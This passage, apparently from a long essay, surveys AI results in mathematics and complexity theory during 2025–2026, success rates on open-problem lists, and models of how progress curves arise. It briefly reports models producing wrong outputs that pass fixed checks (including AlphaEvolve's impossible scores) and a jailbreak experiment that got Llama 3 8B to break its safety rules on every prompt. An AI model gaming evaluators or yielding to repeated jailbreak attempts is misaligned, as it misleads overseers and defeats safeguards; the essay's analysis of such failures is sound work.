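Other limits were strengthened the same month. Fortnow reported that OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that choosing a value for one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. One such constraint is "x is 3 more than y, counting modulo 10".

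If an assignment satisfies every constraint, finding one is easy. An algorithm can choose a value for one variable, use the constraints to work out the values of all the variables connected to it, and try the next value if a contradiction appears. With ten possible values, each connected part of the problem needs at most ten tries. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes very hard when even a few constraints cannot be satisfied. Under his conjecture, for any small fraction, say 1 per cent, and enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which 99 per cent of the constraints can hold at once from those in which at most 1 per cent can.

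Many approximation limits depended on this conjecture. One concerns Max-Cut, the two-group version of MAX-k-CUT. Assigning each node to a group by coin toss puts half the links between the groups on average. An algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links between the groups. It places the nodes on a sphere in many dimensions, pushing linked nodes apart, and then splits them into two groups with a random plane through the sphere's centre.

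The 87.8 per cent comes from the least favourable angle between two linked nodes. At an angle θ, the plane separates them with probability θ/180°, while the link contributed (1 − cos θ)/2 to the total in the optimization that placed them. The ratio of the first value to the second is lowest at about 134°, where it is 0.742/0.845, or 0.878. Theorists had already shown that guaranteeing a higher percentage would be NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture was true. The conjecture has now been proved, so the limit depends only on P ≠ NP.

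For Vertex Cover, a simple method is optimal in the same sense. It repeatedly finds a link that no chosen node touches and chooses both its ends, until every link is covered. Any valid solution must contain at least one end of each of those links, so this method never chooses more than twice as many nodes as necessary. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 1.99 times the minimum.

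Like people, AI systems that design algorithms can't improve these worst-case guarantees, but they can do much better on graphs that come up in practice.

### What VP ≠ VNP limits

A further barrier became a theorem in November 2026, when AI systems proved that VP and VNP are different. These classes are the counterparts of P and NP for calculations made up of additions and multiplications. The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger n × n table, each combines the same n! products, but the permanent adds them all while the determinant subtracts half of them.

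The minus signs in the determinant let a program simplify the table step by step, as in solving linear equations, and compute the result in about n³ operations. This simplification does not work for the permanent, and the best known general formulas take around 2ⁿ operations. VP ≠ VNP means that no sequence of additions and multiplications whose length is polynomial in n can calculate the permanent for ordinary numbers. This limit does not depend on any unproved hypothesis.

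However, the theorem doesn't settle P versus NP, because it restricts a narrower class of methods than P ≠ NP would. It does not cover programs that inspect individual bits, compare numbers or branch. It also applies only to computing the permanent exactly. If no entry in the table is negative, a randomized algorithm can approximate the permanent as closely as one likes in polynomial time. And ruling out polynomial growth still allows running times that grow much more slowly than 2ⁿ, as the refutation of ETH showed for SAT.

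### Does computational hardness cap AI?

One might argue from such results that AI progress must eventually flatten out, because planning, design and scheduling all contain NP-hard problems, and if P ≠ NP, no amount of intelligence will solve all of them quickly.

The premise is probably true, but it is far from enough to establish the conclusion. Worst-case limits apply equally to every solver, so they don't imply that machines will stop improving near the level of human experts. The OpenAI model that won the 2026 AtCoder finals was subject to the same NP-hardness as the people it beat.

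The limits also don't apply to most of the instances that people care about. The tour of the Korean bars is one example, because walking times between real places have structure that a solver can exploit. Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers and neural networks work well on all the problems that matter in practice. P = NP could also be true, but only through an algorithm too slow to use. The refutation of ETH is a milder case of this second possibility.

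Searching for proofs is a problem of this type. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so finding a proof of limited length is a problem in NP. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity that when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems in 2000, theorists joked that proving P = NP would win all seven prizes, since the algorithm would solve the other six problems.

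The October refutations are evidence that NP-hardness does not prevent machines from finding difficult proofs. Claude wrote 14 million tokens while finding its core algorithm, which is fewer than the number of three-word phrases that can be made from a vocabulary of 250 words. An exhaustive search of possible arguments would have got nowhere with so little output. The model must have exploited structure in mathematics, as people do, and NP-hardness implies only that some theorems with short proofs lack such structure.

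Hardness does matter when someone has chosen the instances to be hard. Cryptographers try to design codes with no structure an attacker can exploit, and Computational Complexity names breaking codes as the main task for which people might still need P = NP. Random formulas near the satisfiability threshold are another example. A forecaster can reasonably expect slow progress on such instances because of how they were made and because decades of attempts have failed, but NP-hardness alone would not justify that expectation.

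### Will AI settle P versus NP?

Fortnow expects a long wait for a proof that P ≠ NP, because it would have to rule out every fast algorithm, including every possible setting of the weights in every reasonably sized neural network. Theorists don't understand computation well enough to do this, and can't even explain why neural networks work as well as they do. On the blog Computational Complexity, he compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen cooperate to reach the moon, because too many intermediate steps are missing. He had written there a month earlier that a proof would need new techniques that AI won't produce on its own.

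A commenter named Patrick replied to the December post that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months or days. If so, being confident that AI will fail would mean being confident that people would fail for centuries. Patrick's example is the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it, although a sceptic could once have said that nobody ever would, since a proof must rule out every possible arrangement.

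The reply shows that part of Fortnow's argument is weak, because a theorem can be provable even if it has to rule out infinitely many algorithms. The matrix multiplication bound and VP ≠ VNP both rule out infinitely many, and AI systems proved them within about a day of each other. Aaronson had expected a bound like the one on matrix multiplication to be nearly as hard to prove as P ≠ NP. But both results concern arithmetic calculations, and nobody has shown how to extend such methods to every program that works on bits.

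Patrick's conclusion also depends on a forecast that AI will soon compress centuries of research into months, which is as uncertain as the question he uses it to answer. He is more confident, though not certain, that existing systems will fail. AI has already surprised Fortnow, who in 2022 thought it was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and by November 2026 had given up predicting what it would prove next. His remaining argument is that nobody has a promising approach to P versus NP, and rapid recent progress on other problems does not refute that argument.

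## Open problems given to general-purpose models, 2025–2026

The models that produced the 9/4 exponent and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis were general-purpose systems that their developers had also tried on many other open problems. The famous successes show what such models can do at their best, but calculating how often they succeed also requires the number of problems they tried, which developers have often not disclosed. The success rates available for 2026 range from under 1 per cent to 90 per cent, mostly because the lists of problems differ widely.

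### A false start with the Erdős problems

Since 2023, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has run a website that collects the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that there are 1,179, ranging from minor curiosities to central problems of number theory and combinatorics.

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems listed as open on erdosproblems.com. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers but produced no new ones, and the staff withdrew the claim.

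The same mistake happened again on Christmas Day, when two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that a model had solved Erdős problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind had Gemini work through 700 problems marked as open. It solved four (0.6 per cent) and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so over two-thirds of its successes were literature searches.

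On 4 January, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, and another AI tool formally checked the proof. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problems sound easier than they were. According to Dahlgren's *AI for mathematics* (2026), AI tools had helped to solve around 50 Erdős problems by late March. Before people used AI much on these problems, the site had changed 111 of them from open to solved in 20 months, and some of those changes also reflected old proofs.

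In May, a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 problems (2.5 per cent), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem tried. That count overstates the result because the 353 included parts and variants of the same problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) found that the nine solutions covered seven problems and unambiguously settled four of them.

### First Proof

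The First Proof project avoids uncertainty about which problems are open by using ones that mathematicians have recently solved in their own research but not published. Each problem has a fairly short proof that no model can look up.

In the first round, in February 2026, the organizers posted ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them. OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that at least five of the model's ten proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had withdrawn a sixth after experts found it wrong. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The model solved two of the problems at first and at least three more as training continued. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded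 that "artificial intelligence is not about to replace mathematicians".

For the second round, the organizers ran every system themselves, without human input, and thirty experts graded the anonymized proofs. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that seven problems were each solved by at least one of four systems. The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. They tended to explain routine steps in detail but pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result.

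First Proof (2026) repeated the exercise in October. Two systems took part in both rounds: OpenAI's best public model, given each problem once, and ProofCouncil, a program built by academics that calls such models many times and checks their output.

| Round | OpenAI model | Solved, of 10 | Cost | ProofCouncil: solved, of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | 7 | $3,200 |
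| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 | 9 | $1,888 |

The OpenAI model's cost per solved problem fell from about $23 to $5. The improvement in accuracy is less certain, because the problems were new each time and a difference of two problems out of ten could easily be luck. The human proofs for the October problems could also be up to 12 pages long, compared with eight in June, so those problems may have been harder.

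### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

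Erdős did better by using a longer distance on the same grid. Two points that differ by 1 in one direction and 8 in the other are √65 apart, because 1 + 64 = 65, and so are points that differ by 4 and 7, because 16 + 49 = 65. These differences can come in either order and with either sign, so each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at this distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances and gives about 8n pairs.

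The number 65 can be written in two such ways because it is 5 × 13, and both primes split in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The primes split as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of each gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which are the two differences above. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of directions, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32 directions.

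But each new prime is larger than the last, and the grid must be wider than the distance. The number of pairs therefore grows only as

n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this was essentially the best possible, meaning that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

The model's construction does this by replacing the Gaussian integers with number systems of higher and higher degree, in which one ordinary prime can split into many factors instead of two. The number of directions can then keep doubling without new, larger primes. The points come from a grid in many dimensions, projected onto the plane. As the degree rises, the numbers of points and directions both grow exponentially, so the number of directions is a fixed power of the number of points.

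The whole numbers of such a system usually become too sparse as the degree rises, but the model used infinite class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory, to show that suitable systems exist at arbitrarily high degree. Number theorists knew this tool well, but nobody had applied it successfully to the problem.

The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that for infinitely many n, the construction gives at least n¹·⁰¹⁴ pairs. The proven upper limit is about n¹·³³³, which leaves a large gap. The gain doesn't show at ordinary sizes. Taken literally, Sawin's formula gives 8 pairs per point, as many as the √65 grid, only at about 3 × 10⁶⁴ points. Still, the record clearly advanced in a step, since the best construction had hardly changed in 80 years.

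Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a shorter version. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, and says it was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Staff were testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, but the company did not publish the cost or how many problems the collection contained, so the success rate is unknown.

### Ten results from Astra

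The next announcement, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came on 1 August. It presents results by an internal version of Astra on problems whose main question had gone at least ten years without progress. One problem concerns how many guests a party needs to guarantee three whose relationships with each other are all of the same kind. The classic version has two kinds of relationship, acquaintances and strangers, and this one has k. Astra proved that, for every constant c, the number of guests needed exceeds cᵏ once k is large enough.

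Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in tokens at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and Astra then wrote a Lean proof for each argument. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no unproved steps.

The $2,000 covers only the successes. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many attempts failed. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had tried other major problems without success, including some of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, but had not spent much on any of them. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that Astra had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the conjectures it tried. If the figure was 2 per cent and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all the attempts together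 cost $100,000, or $10,000 per result.

### Lists fixed in advance

The research institute Epoch AI maintains two lists of problems meant to supply the missing denominator, the number of problems attempted. It announced the pilot version of one, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, it already seemed likely then that AI would soon solve problems no person had solved. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board rated their importance. Each solution must be an object or algorithm that a program can check. In routine tests, each model gets four attempts per problem and up to a million tokens of output per attempt, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

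By August, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems (6 per cent), mostly less interesting ones. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems have no solution of the required kind, which would make the rate among solvable problems about 7 to 10 per cent.

Maintaining a fixed list of open problems still requires judgement. Barreto and Price obtained the first AI solution to a FrontierMath open problem, a question that the mathematician Will Brian had posed with a colleague in 2019 and had tried several times to solve. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian planned to publish the solution. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because it judged it not notable enough, and also removed two others whose checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

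In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked another problem as solved by AI, crediting three people and Claude. The problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their 668 positions. This was the smallest size for which such a table seemed possible but nobody had found one. A day earlier, Epoch AI had credited the solution of a different problem to people, because the team behind it could not separate its own ideas from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for such cases.

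The second list, FrontierMath Erdős, contains 68 conjectures that Bloom chose as the most difficult and interesting of the 652 still open on his site. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, which removes any doubt that a solution is correct but may penalize a model that finds an argument it can't formalize. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

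Further attempts by Astra with larger budgets brought its total to five. One of the new solutions concerns a question Erdős had worked on since 1931: how small can the largest of n positive whole numbers be if no two different selections from them have the same sum? For n = 4, the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets where it was 22 per cent of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the maximum can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

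The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, or $10,000 per solution. Including the extra attempts, the total was over $220,000 for five solutions, or about $44,000 each. About eleven times the compute spending therefore produced two and a half times the solutions. Results were fairly consistent across repeated attempts. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 completed attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures produced no solutions.

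### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published the release that also contained the matrix multiplication algorithm and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given to an internal model. That is a rate of 9 per cent. Their analysis for the research group Paradigm 3 gives these figures:

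| Share of the 372 results | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Problem fully solved, according to OpenAI | 63 |
| Special cases solved | 27 |
| Complete Lean proof | 42 |
| Obtained by counterexample | 21 |

The success rate is about 6 per cent if only full solutions count. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard this as normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

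The small share of counterexamples matters when comparing these results with those of program search. Program search can find an object that breaks a conjecture but not a general argument, so nearly four-fifths of the October results are of a kind it cannot produce. Most of them could not be included in FrontierMath: Open Problems either, because a program can rarely check a general argument unless it is written in Lean.

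OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much, OpenAI spent about eleven times that per result, or between $1,000 and $11,000.

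A few results needed far more. The company says it did not use the standard procedure to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might lie. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the company had spent at least about $15 million a month earlier on solving a version of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Both people and AI made crucial contributions to that solution.

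### Why the rates do not form a curve

These are the success rates with a published denominator:

| Date (2026) | System | List | Tried | Solved | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini | Erdős problems marked open | 700 | 4 | 0.6 |
| February | OpenAI internal model | First Proof | 10 | at least 5 | 50 |
| May | DeepMind agent | Erdős problems already in formal language | 353 | 9 | 2.5 |
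| August | All AI systems | FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 | 3 | 6 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | First Proof | 10 | 7 | 70 |
| October | OpenAI internal model | OpenAI's own selection | about 4,000 | 372 | 9 |

Scores were much lower in September than in February because the problems were harder, so these results can't be read as a trend in AI's mathematical ability. People had already found short proofs for everything in First Proof, while most of the 68 Erdős conjectures had remained unsolved despite decades of effort. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3 per cent on the Erdős conjectures and, about a month later, 70 per cent on First Proof with a much smaller budget.

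Lists of open problems also get harder as models improve, because the solved problems drop out. Bloom made his selection after AI systems had solved several of the best-known Erdős problems, so a model that scored 3 per cent on the remainder might have scored much higher on the January list. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9 per cent with 45 per cent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The internal model is unlikely to have become five times worse, so the two figures probably reflect different problems or budgets.

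Only comparisons on the same problems avoid this. The best available is Adamczewski and Bloom's test of five models, which so far covers only one point in time.

### A sudden rise, or a threshold crossed?

In January a paper reported four new solutions, and in October OpenAI released 372 results in one day. One explanation for the increase is that models suddenly became much better at mathematics. Another is that they improved steadily and became able to solve many problems at about the same time, just as people began giving them far more problems.

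A calculation shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 problems follows a bell curve, and a model's ability rises by half a standard deviation every three months. When its ability is three standard deviations below the average difficulty, the model can solve about 5 of the problems. Three months later it can solve 25, then 91, then 267. The number of solutions has grown about fiftyfold in nine months, although ability rose by the same amount each time. A developer who tried only 100 of the problems would expect at most one solution at the second stage and about seven at the last. Trying all 4,000 would multiply the count by another 40.

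People tried many more problems during 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August, and 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of that rise may have come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI, but that probably doesn't explain all of a sixfold increase in four months.

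The most direct evidence for steady growth came just after the Astra announcement. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the same ten problems to the company's Fable model, with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Users also got both Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol to prove one of the ten, on the existence of a certain kind of group, in an ordinary chat window. These models could solve some of the problems before Astra's results appeared, but either nobody had asked them to or nobody had reported the result.

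The mathematician Elliot Glazer sees two step changes in AI's ability to do mathematics on its own, OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and Sol in 2026, and treats the rest as ordinary scaling. He concluded that Astra was not a step change over Sol and that OpenAI had mainly made a concerted effort to find problems Astra could solve.

Fable's score of five out of ten doesn't show that it was half as good as Astra, because the test was biased in both directions. Alpöge knew that the ten problems were within reach of a model, so he could keep trying where he might otherwise have given up. AlphaEvolve's work on Nikodym sets showed how useful such knowledge is. But the list consisted entirely of problems that Astra had solved. If Alpöge had started from a list of Fable's successes and given it to Astra, Astra might also have missed some.

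Other evidence points to a real gain in ability. A month before the announcement, Henry Yuen, a theorist who had worked for years on one of the ten problems, tried GPT-5.5 on it, and the model made little progress. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, Astra was clearly better on two of the 68 conjectures. The score of two to zero could be luck on its own, but Astra solved the same two every time it tried them again, ten attempts in all, while each of the other four models failed on both.

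The nature of the solutions helps explain how a moderate gain could make so many problems solvable. In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) described even the most impressive AI results as applications of known techniques. The October release contained many more of this kind. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), was "stunned" to recognize his own favourite trick in the solutions to two problems very far from each other. A model trained on the whole literature has thousands of such tricks available. Once it can complete a long argument without a mistake, every problem that needs only an unfamiliar combination of known tools becomes solvable at about the same time.

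Steady growth past a threshold explains the August results better than a sudden leap does, since older models could solve half the list. This explanation is weaker for the later results. In early August, Brown had no success to report on the Clay Institute's problems. The Navier–Stokes result came five weeks later, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models on 20 November. Compute explains part of this progress, since the Navier–Stokes effort cost about 7,500 times as much as the tokens behind all ten Astra solutions. It is hard to judge from successes alone how much of the rest is due to ability.

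The next few counts of new solutions could also fall even while the models are still improving, because good open problems may run short. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because there was no longer any point. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", which could make them scarce.

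Giving the October problems to the models of early 2026, with the same three hours each, would separate the two explanations better than any new list of problems. If those models solved a large share, most of the apparent jump would have come from people giving models open problems to solve, rather than from improvements in the models. The early 2026 models finished training before the solutions appeared, so the test can be run for as long as their developers keep them available.

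## What the cases share and where they differ

A steadily improving model can seem to leap ahead when many open problems come within its reach at about the same time. Whether that also explains the other cases depends partly on what researchers measured, which varies widely:

| Case | What researchers measured | Against | Shape | Known cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | Competition formulas solved | Year, or rounds of agents' work | Smooth over a decade, uneven from year to year | Proved for the standard method on some formulas, not for SAT solving as a whole |
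| Models that solve instances directly | Excess tour length, or formulas judged correctly | Training compute, number of cities or variables | Smooth for tours, a steep drop for formulas | None near the sizes where models fail |
| Programming contests | Rank and score | Date, or time allowed | Rapid rise, too few contests for a trend | First place for rank; unknown for most scores |
| New constructions | Value of the record | Date, or time within a search | Jumps within a search, shrinking gains between systems | Proven bounds, mostly loose |
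| Matrix multiplication | Exponent | Year | Nearly flat from 1987, then a step | Yes, exactly 9/4 |
| Worst-case 3-SAT | Best proven running time | Year | Nearly flat for 15 years, then a step | Only under unproved hypotheses |
| Open problems | Number or share solved | Month | Sharp rise in number; shares not comparable | None for most problems |

The smooth curves mostly come from averages over hundreds of formulas or many tours, while the clearest steps come from single records. A small model shows that averaging alone could produce this difference.

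### One trend, three shapes

Suppose an AI system's ability a starts at zero and rises by one point a month, and its chance of solving a problem of difficulty d follows the logistic curve

1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

The chance is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty, about 5 per cent when ability is three points short, and about 95 per cent when it is three points ahead. This is what happens to one problem of difficulty 25 and to three different lists of 100 problems:

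| Month | Chance of solving the one problem (%) | Solved: difficulties spread from 0 to 50 | Solved: difficulties bunched from 24 to 26 | Solved: 30 spread from 0 to 15, 70 impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | under 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 40 | 1 | 30 |
| 22 | 5 | 44 | 5 | 30 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 28 | 95 | 56 | 95 | 30 |
| 30 | 99 | 60 | 99 | 30 |

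Ability rises at the same rate in every column. The spread-out list gains two solutions a month, while the bunched list goes from 1 solution to 99 in ten months. The single problem goes from rarely to nearly always solved in about six months, and would take the same time at any difficulty.

Progress on the list with 70 impossible problems matches progress on the spread-out list for a year and then stops. The same plateau would appear if those 70 problems were solvable but had difficulties of 60 or more, though progress would then resume as ability approached 60. Nobody could tell from the plateau alone whether the 70 problems were impossible or just hard.

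In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) produced this effect in a real network. They trained it on 500 small tasks, some far more frequent than others. The network learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while its average error fell smoothly along a power law.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits nearly the same logistic formula to 1,324 scores from 179 language models on 38 benchmarks. Its formula multiplies the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty by a slope, which is lower for benchmarks whose tasks vary more in difficulty. The paper estimates that the ability of the best models rose steadily by about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, scores would take eight years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and one year on a benchmark with a slope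 of 8.

The fit is far from perfect, because one number can't describe every strength of a model. Some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates the difficulty of individual tasks from models' results, finds that real curves are somewhat bumpy because tasks are uneven.

Progress on a single problem looks like a step only if the logistic curve is steep. If the curve were ten times flatter, the rise from 5 to 95 per cent would take almost five years instead of six months. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports such a flat curve for ordinary office work. Experienced workers judged language models' output on more than 6,000 kinds of task. When a task took people ten times as long, the models' success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower. The decline is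 much steeper on the software and research tasks that the evaluation group METR collected.

Combinatorial problems are probably nearer the steep end because a single error can invalidate a solution. A truth assignment that violates one clause of a formula does not satisfy it, whereas a manager may accept a memo with a weak paragraph.

### More attempts instead of more ability

A developer can also make up for limited ability by trying more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

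1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 10 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and more than 99.99 per cent after 1,000.

Averages over many problems rise much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. For most models and tasks, the logarithm of the share solved followed a power law in the number of attempts, although the power law fitted some curves poorly.

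The failure rate on each individual problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across problems falls more slowly, as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by the mix of problems. The easier problems are soon solved, so the remaining failures come increasingly from harder ones. If the problems' chances of being solved on each attempt were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), or about 9 per cent after 10 attempts, 1 per cent after 100 and 0.1 per cent after 1,000.

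If the density of problems with a small chance p of being solved per attempt is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share still unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b). With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the number of unsolved problems. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law that continues as attempts increase implies that there are many very hard problems.

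The power law disappears when there are too few very hard problems. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly tried to get models to break their safety rules. With Llama 3 8B, they succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, and the curve fell faster than a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that the curve falls this fast whenever very hard problems are rare enough. On any finite list of problems, a power law must also end once there are enough attempts to solve the hardest solvable one.

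Knowing how success chances vary across problems can help with forecasting. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this distribution from relatively few attempts and used it to predict the power law. Fitting the power law directly took 100 to 10,000 times as much compute for the same accuracy.

### When more attempts do not help

Repeated attempts don't help if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is effectively zero. On the programming problems where Gemma-2B improved so much, no Pythia model found a solution in 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

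A zero chance of success is hard to distinguish from a small one. GPT-6 Astra made 172 attempts on 56 Erdős conjectures, about three each, and all of them failed. If its chance had been 2 per cent per attempt on every conjecture, the probability of that result would have been only 3 per cent, but at 1 per cent it would have been about one in six. With a 1 per cent chance, 100 attempts per conjecture would solve about 35 of the 56, whereas with a zero chance they would solve none. Those attempts would cost $1.7 million in total if each cost $300.

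Extra attempts also achieve little if nobody can pick out the right answer. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a set of mathematics problems with no automatic checker. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 79.8 to 95.3 per cent. When they chose one answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the success rate rose only from 38.7 to 39.8 per cent.

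A faulty evaluator also limits the benefit of generating more programs. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's programs are correct, and another 0.5 per cent are wrong but pass the tests. About two thirds of the accepted programs will be correct, however many the model writes. On a harder problem, where 0.01 per cent are correct and 0.5 per cent are wrong but pass, only about 2 per cent of the accepted programs will be correct.

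*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) took programs that had passed an original set of tests and checked them against a much larger set. The programs from weaker models were more often wrong. For some of these models, no number of attempts would match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers included a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

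*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check, and recommends measuring an evaluator's error rate again whenever the model changes. AlphaEvolve's impossible scores on a badly estimated integral are an extreme example. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the exception because these checkers don't accept false proofs. That may be one reason why making many attempts has worked so well in mathematics.

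### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply.

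In one of their examples, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, which at first looked like a limit. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame, but PaLM, a larger model without the design changes they had suggested, later beat chance.

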